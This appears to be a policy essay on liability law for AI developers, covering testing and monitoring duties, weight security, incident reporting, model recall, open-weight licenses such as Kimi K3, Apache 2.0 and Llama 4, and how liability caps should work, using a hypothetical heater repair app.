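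A disclaimer doesn't remove the claims of people who never agreed to it, so a legislature that wants to help them has to make those claims easier to win. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

The main objection is that a vague duty to prevent misuse encourages developers to make their models refuse defensively, even when someone smells gas and needs to know how to close the valve. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) opposes broad immunity for harmful AI output but also warns against broad liability. It argues that the law should consider how models work and encourage investment in specific safety techniques.

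A statute can define these duties by naming steps that a regulator can check, such as testing for particular dangerous abilities and monitoring accounts for signs of their use. The product liability bill from the Future of Life Institute lists many such steps. Some, such as refusals that are "reasonably robust" against users' tricks, would be too vague to support a fine but work well enough as factors for a court to weigh. The list should also include the value of useful answers that a safeguard would block.

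Securing the weights raises fewer problems of this kind, because guarding a file doesn't make the model less helpful. A statute could require developers to limit who can copy the weights and to log every access. Only the developer and its cloud company can take these precautions. Both are usually large businesses, so they can divide the cost between themselves, but neither should be able to pass it on to the repair app's owner.

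It is a close question whether people harmed by attacks using stolen weights should have a guaranteed claim. They may never be able to prove which model the attacker used, and both the theft and the attack are crimes committed by someone other than the defendant. A fine avoids these difficulties because the state can impose it before anyone uses the stolen copy. The law should leave victims free to sue for negligence, but a special right to sue would add little until investigators can trace attacks to particular weights.

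### Disclosure, incident reports and later warnings

Truthful disclosure is the easiest case, because a lie takes away the information the customer needs to price the risk. Even the RISE Act, which would shield some developers from lawsuits, would allow claims for "fraud" and "knowing misrepresentation," according to the text on congress.wiki. Refraining from lying also costs almost nothing, so small developers have little reason to object to the expense.

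But a developer can disclose only what it knows, so a strict disclosure duty might lead it to stop looking for dangers. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that obligations should reflect a company's "actual knowledge and control". This is persuasive about control, since nobody should have to do the impossible, but less so about knowledge, because a developer could then escape the obligation by skipping its tests.

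The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill offers a better answer. It covers risks that a developer should have known about, and requires developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. A developer that never ran the tests would have no results to produce, and if records are missing, a court may draw an adverse inference, meaning it can assume they would have hurt the developer's case.

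American evidence law stops plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove that a company was negligent, but it doesn't protect test results, so developers still have a reason not to run tests. Regulators could offset this by reducing fines for developers that find a danger themselves and report it promptly.

Incident reports go to regulators, and an injured person could rarely prove that a report would have prevented the injury, so it is enough for the state to enforce the reporting duty. The law should still override confidentiality clauses, because a bank might otherwise forbid the developer to report an incident in the bank's systems. The developer could leave out the bank's customer data without delaying the report.

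A later warning goes to people who can act on it. Suppose the developer discovers in March that its model gives wrong answers about one brand of heater but tells nobody. In May the subscriber follows one of those answers and the heater explodes. The subscriber couldn't have accounted for the hidden danger in the price, and a warning might well have prevented the explosion, so the subscriber's claim should survive any waiver.

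### Correcting or withdrawing a dangerous model

Some subscribers won't read a warning, so the developer may have to change the model. A company that hosts a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. American law rarely requires sellers to fix products that are already on the market. Under section 11 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a seller is generally liable for failing to recall a product only if the government ordered the recall or the seller began one and carried it out carelessly. Legislators would therefore have to create the duty.

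This is a difficult question because withdrawing a model can also hurt people. If a hospital uses a model to decide which patients need urgent care, shutting it down overnight could be worse than leaving a rare error in place for a week. A narrower duty would let the developer choose among correcting, restricting and withdrawing the model. It would begin once the developer has good reason to believe the model is likely to cause serious injury and a warning won't be enough. The repair app's developer, for example, could block questions about gas but let the app keep answering questions about paint.

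This duty would sometimes conflict with an uptime guarantee. A developer that guarantees 99.9% availability can be offline for less than nine hours a year, so a deployer could sue it for shutting down a dangerous model for two days. The statute should bar that claim, though the deployer should get a refund for the service it didn't receive.

### Accuracy, uptime and copyright

Accuracy for a customer's chosen task is the clearest example of something businesses can sensibly negotiate. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026) describes the arguments on both sides when a vendor uses AI to do work for a customer. The customer argues that the vendor chose the model and can best test its output, so a security flaw in AI-written code is no different from a programmer's mistake. The vendor replies that the customer may have supplied bad data or relied on the result without checking it.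 Each argument fits only some projects, so a single mandatory rule would often put the cost on the wrong company.

An insurer can test a claims-sorting model on thousands of old claims before using it. If the insurer then accepts a lower price in return for bearing the errors, the law has no good reason to interfere. The same applies to clauses that make a business customer check the outputs. UK suppliers now commonly use such clauses, according to EM Law (2026).

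Small deployers have less choice. *The AI Indemnification Gap* (Pan, 2026) describes who bears the losses that a developer's indemnity doesn't cover. If the repair app's owner copies the developer's exclusions into the app's own terms, subscribers bear them. Otherwise, the owner becomes the subscribers' insurer without having priced the risk.

Stanford Law School's *Fixing the Galactic Disclaimer Problem in AI Warranties* (2024) proposes a stricter rule, requiring developers to offer warranties consistent with principles such as accuracy, ethics, objectivity and security. A security warranty could work, but a warranty of accuracy or objectivity would be almost impossible to enforce for a general-purpose chatbot, because what counts as accurate depends on the task, which the developer may never have heard of. Developers would probably respond by refusing many tasks or by writing warranties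 so narrow that they promised nothing.

The parties can settle accuracy by contract, but developers shouldn't be able to waive liability for injuries. A developer needn't promise that every answer about heaters is right, but if it carelessly released a model that gives dangerous answers, the subscriber should be able to recover the full $400,000.

Uptime needs no special protection because it's easy to measure, customers can compare providers, and a deployer that can't tolerate an outage can pay for a backup.

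Copyright indemnities are a slightly harder case because the developer knows far more than its customers about what it used for training. But a copyright owner keeps its claim whatever the developer and deployer agree, money can usually compensate for the loss, and the leading developers already offer these indemnities to business customers voluntarily.

### What open-weight licenses disclaim

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, don't fit the table as neatly. One example is *Kimi-K3*, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 27, 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). As of October 13, Onyx (2026) ranked it as the strongest open-weight model on its leaderboard.

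Under the license, Moonshot AI provides the model and its outputs "as is" and accepts no liability "in an action of contract, tort or otherwise". A customer relying on that license is therefore entitled to even less than the subscriber with a $180 cap. Several other leading models use standard open-source licenses, such as the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License Version 2.0* (2004). Meta wrote its own license for Llama 4.

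| License | What it excludes | Exceptions | Who must indemnify the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | All liability | None stated | Nobody |
| Apache 2.0 | All damages owed to the user | Liability that the law requires, "such as deliberate and grossly negligent acts" | Redistributors that offer their own warranty, for claims resulting from it |
| Llama 4 | Lost profits and indirect or punitive damages, even for negligence or a defective product | None stated | Every licensee, for outsiders' claims related to its use or distribution of the model |

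Llama 4's license is milder than the others about the licensee's own direct losses but much harsher about claims by outsiders. If the repair app ran on Llama 4, its owner would have to reimburse Meta for whatever a court made Meta pay the bystander, even though Meta charged nothing for the model. The use policy archived by ScanCode LicenseDB also requires licensees to tell end users about "any known dangers of your AI system", but the license contains no promise by Meta to tell licensees about the dangers it knows of.

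These terms can't bind the bystander, and they would probably be unenforceable under California law if the developer had been grossly negligent. They matter most to small companies that build on free models and then have to pay for injuries themselves.

Better licenses would help a little. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a version of the Apache license for AI models. The license still disclaims warranties, including for the model's outputs, but it requires anyone who distributes a modified model to say prominently in its documentation that they changed it. That notice could help a court work out who removed a safeguard.

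### Duties for models that nobody can recall

Once somebody downloads a model, the developer can no longer revoke access to that copy, update its safeguards or shut it down, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out. A license doesn't restore these powers. The Apache license is irrevocable, so a developer can't withdraw permission even after discovering a danger. Meta can end the license of someone who breaks its rules and demand that they delete the model, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that open-weight developers generally can't trace misuse to its source.

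These developers therefore could not comply with a law that ordered them to recall a model, so the law should instead require more of them before release. The developer should test the model both with its safeguards and after training them away, because some users will remove them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that people with access to a model can trivially disable safety tools released alongside it. The developer could also host the model for several months and publish the weights only if no serious danger appears.

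A developer can still carry out some duties after publishing a model. It can issue a warning, release a corrected version and stop distributing the old one, although it can't make users switch. It may also know its biggest commercial users. For example, Moonshot AI requires companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in annual revenue to enter a separate agreement with it before they use Kimi K3 commercially. A developer that can make large hosts sign a contract to protect its business can also use that contract to require monitoring and prompt updates.

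**Hosting companies** should have duties of their own. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) favors making commercial distributors, cloud companies and fine-tuning services liable for foreseeable harm from missing or defective safeguards. This liability makes sense for a model as large as Kimi K3, which few people can run at home. It works less well for smaller models and compressed copies, which a criminal may be able to run without a host.

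A deployer that substantially modifies a model can be liable as its developer under the AI LEAD Act, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The Future of Life Institute would keep the original developer liable for any modification that it "knew or should have known the release would enable". Developers generally know that users can train refusals away, so they could almost never use that kind of modification as a defense.

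A fairer rule would assign responsibility based on whether the danger was already in the published weights. If someone removes a model's refusals and it then explains how to make a pathogen, the developer should be responsible because it released that ability. But someone who trains the model on a faulty gas repair manual should be responsible for the bad advice they added.

Another problem with the Future of Life Institute's bill is that it would apply to any harm that occurs after it takes effect, even if the developer released the model years earlier. A company that hosts its model could fix or withdraw it in the 90 days before the law takes effect, but a company that had already published the weights could do neither. Legislators should exempt weights published before the law passed, unless the developer already knew of the danger.

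The AI LEAD Act would hold deployers liable in place of foreign developers that American courts can't reach. But if the developer is solvent and before the court, a deployer that did nothing wrong would be dismissed from the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. The rule would give American companies a reason to prefer models whose developers can be sued.

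### The case for protecting open models

Microsoft says more than 270 companies and organizations, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, have signed its open letter in favor of open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter concedes that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control". It argues that defenders need models as capable as attackers', that outside researchers can find flaws in open models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" but doesn't discuss who should pay when an open model injures someone.

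These are good arguments against banning open models, but they don't justify waiving liability for carelessness. A developer can publish weights and still be responsible for testing them first. The letter also favors protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is reasonable for bad advice about heaters, where a regulator can learn from early accidents. For biological weapons, a convincing test result should count as a demonstration, because waiting for an attack could lead to thousands of deaths.

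Slater describes how open-source groups won changes to California's age-verification rules for operating systems after warning that volunteer projects often have no user accounts and couldn't check anyone's age. The revised bill excludes anyone who distributes an operating system under a license to "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. The same exemption would be a mistake for dangerous AI models because it depends on the license and not on what the software can do, so it would exempt even a model that can design pathogens.

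Small developers have a stronger claim to special treatment. The policy writer Dean Ball warns in a draft federal statute that a patchwork of state rules on training, testing and release would burden startups and open-source communities in particular. The draft would preserve general state law, including contract and consumer protection law, so a state could presumably still void liability waivers under rules that apply to every industry. The Future of Life Institute's bill, by contrast, sets no minimum company size, so a two-person company that maintains a sufficiently capable model would have the same legal status as OpenAI.

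*The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a proposal by Wong, writing for the R Street Institute in 2025, to give developers of lower-risk open models broad protection from liability for other people's misuse. An educational tool would qualify, but higher-risk uses presumably wouldn't. Dividing models by risk is better than dividing developers by size, because a pathogen is just as deadly if a small company's model helped design it. Size is still a sensible basis for deciding who must file paperwork such as quarterly reports, which cost a developer about the same however many customers it has.

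Fining a developer because thieves copied its model's weights would make little sense if the developer could lawfully have published them itself. If a model is dangerous enough to need protection from thieves, the law should also restrict its publication. MAIAM similarly reserves open release for its two lower tiers of models.

### Caps that bind businesses but not injured people

Businesses and their customers don't need the same protection. A middle course would let businesses negotiate caps on what they owe each other, while injured people who proved their case could always recover in full.

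Suppose a national heating company builds a repair app on a frontier model and negotiates a $5 million cap on the developer's liability to it for property damage and lost revenue. The developer fails to test the model properly, and the model's bad advice leads to burns for 30 of the heating company's customers, who lose $400,000 each. The company also loses $2 million in property and $8 million in revenue. Its contract requires it to indemnify the developer, and the terms its customers accepted limit each of them to $180. The table shows who would recover what, assuming the heating company wasn't at fault.

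| Rule | Customers recover | Heating company recovers for its own losses | Developer finally pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts enforce every term | $5,400 | $5 million | $5 million |
| Middle course | $12 million | $5 million | $17 million |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | $12 million | $7 million | $19 million |

The heating company gets $2 million more under the bill because product liability usually covers damage to a business's other property, and the bill voids limits on such claims. The negotiated cap would still apply to the company's lost revenue. Injured people get the same result under both approaches.

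The middle course works only if the cap doesn't apply to reimbursement for injuries. The burned customers might sue the heating company, which would pay them $12 million and then ask the developer for reimbursement. If the $5 million cap covered that request, the heating company would bear at least $7 million of the cost of the developer's mistake, so the cap would work as an indemnity. A statute should therefore void indemnities for the developer's own failures and also exclude these reimbursements from caps.

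Legislators would also have to define what counts as a negotiated cap. The repair app's owner clicked "I agree" to a $60,000 limit with no chance to change it. A rule that a cap is enforceable only if the developer offered a higher one at a stated price would be simpler than a reasonableness test. Developers might set that price absurdly high, so a regulator or court would still need the power to reject sham offers.

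Large businesses may object that they should be free to accept the developer's share of injury costs as well. That's reasonable if they can judge the safeguards and pay for the harm, as a well-informed bank might. An exception could require the developer to share its test results, the bank to carry enough insurance, and both companies to remain liable to the people who were hurt. The exception shouldn't cover catastrophic misuse, since no bank's insurance would be large enough.

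A clear rule would also help insurers. According to PLUS (2026), an insurance industry group, insurers evaluating a claim against a business that uses AI consider how much of its liability the business can shift to the developer. That now depends on the contract and on whether a court would enforce it.

Uncapped liability for injuries would still drive some small companies out of risky markets. Britain has banned limits on liability for negligent injury since the 1970s, and AI developers still sell there, which suggests that most could operate under the rule. A company that can't afford to insure a risky product, such as an app that gives advice about gas, can still sell a less risky one, such as an app that gives advice about paint.
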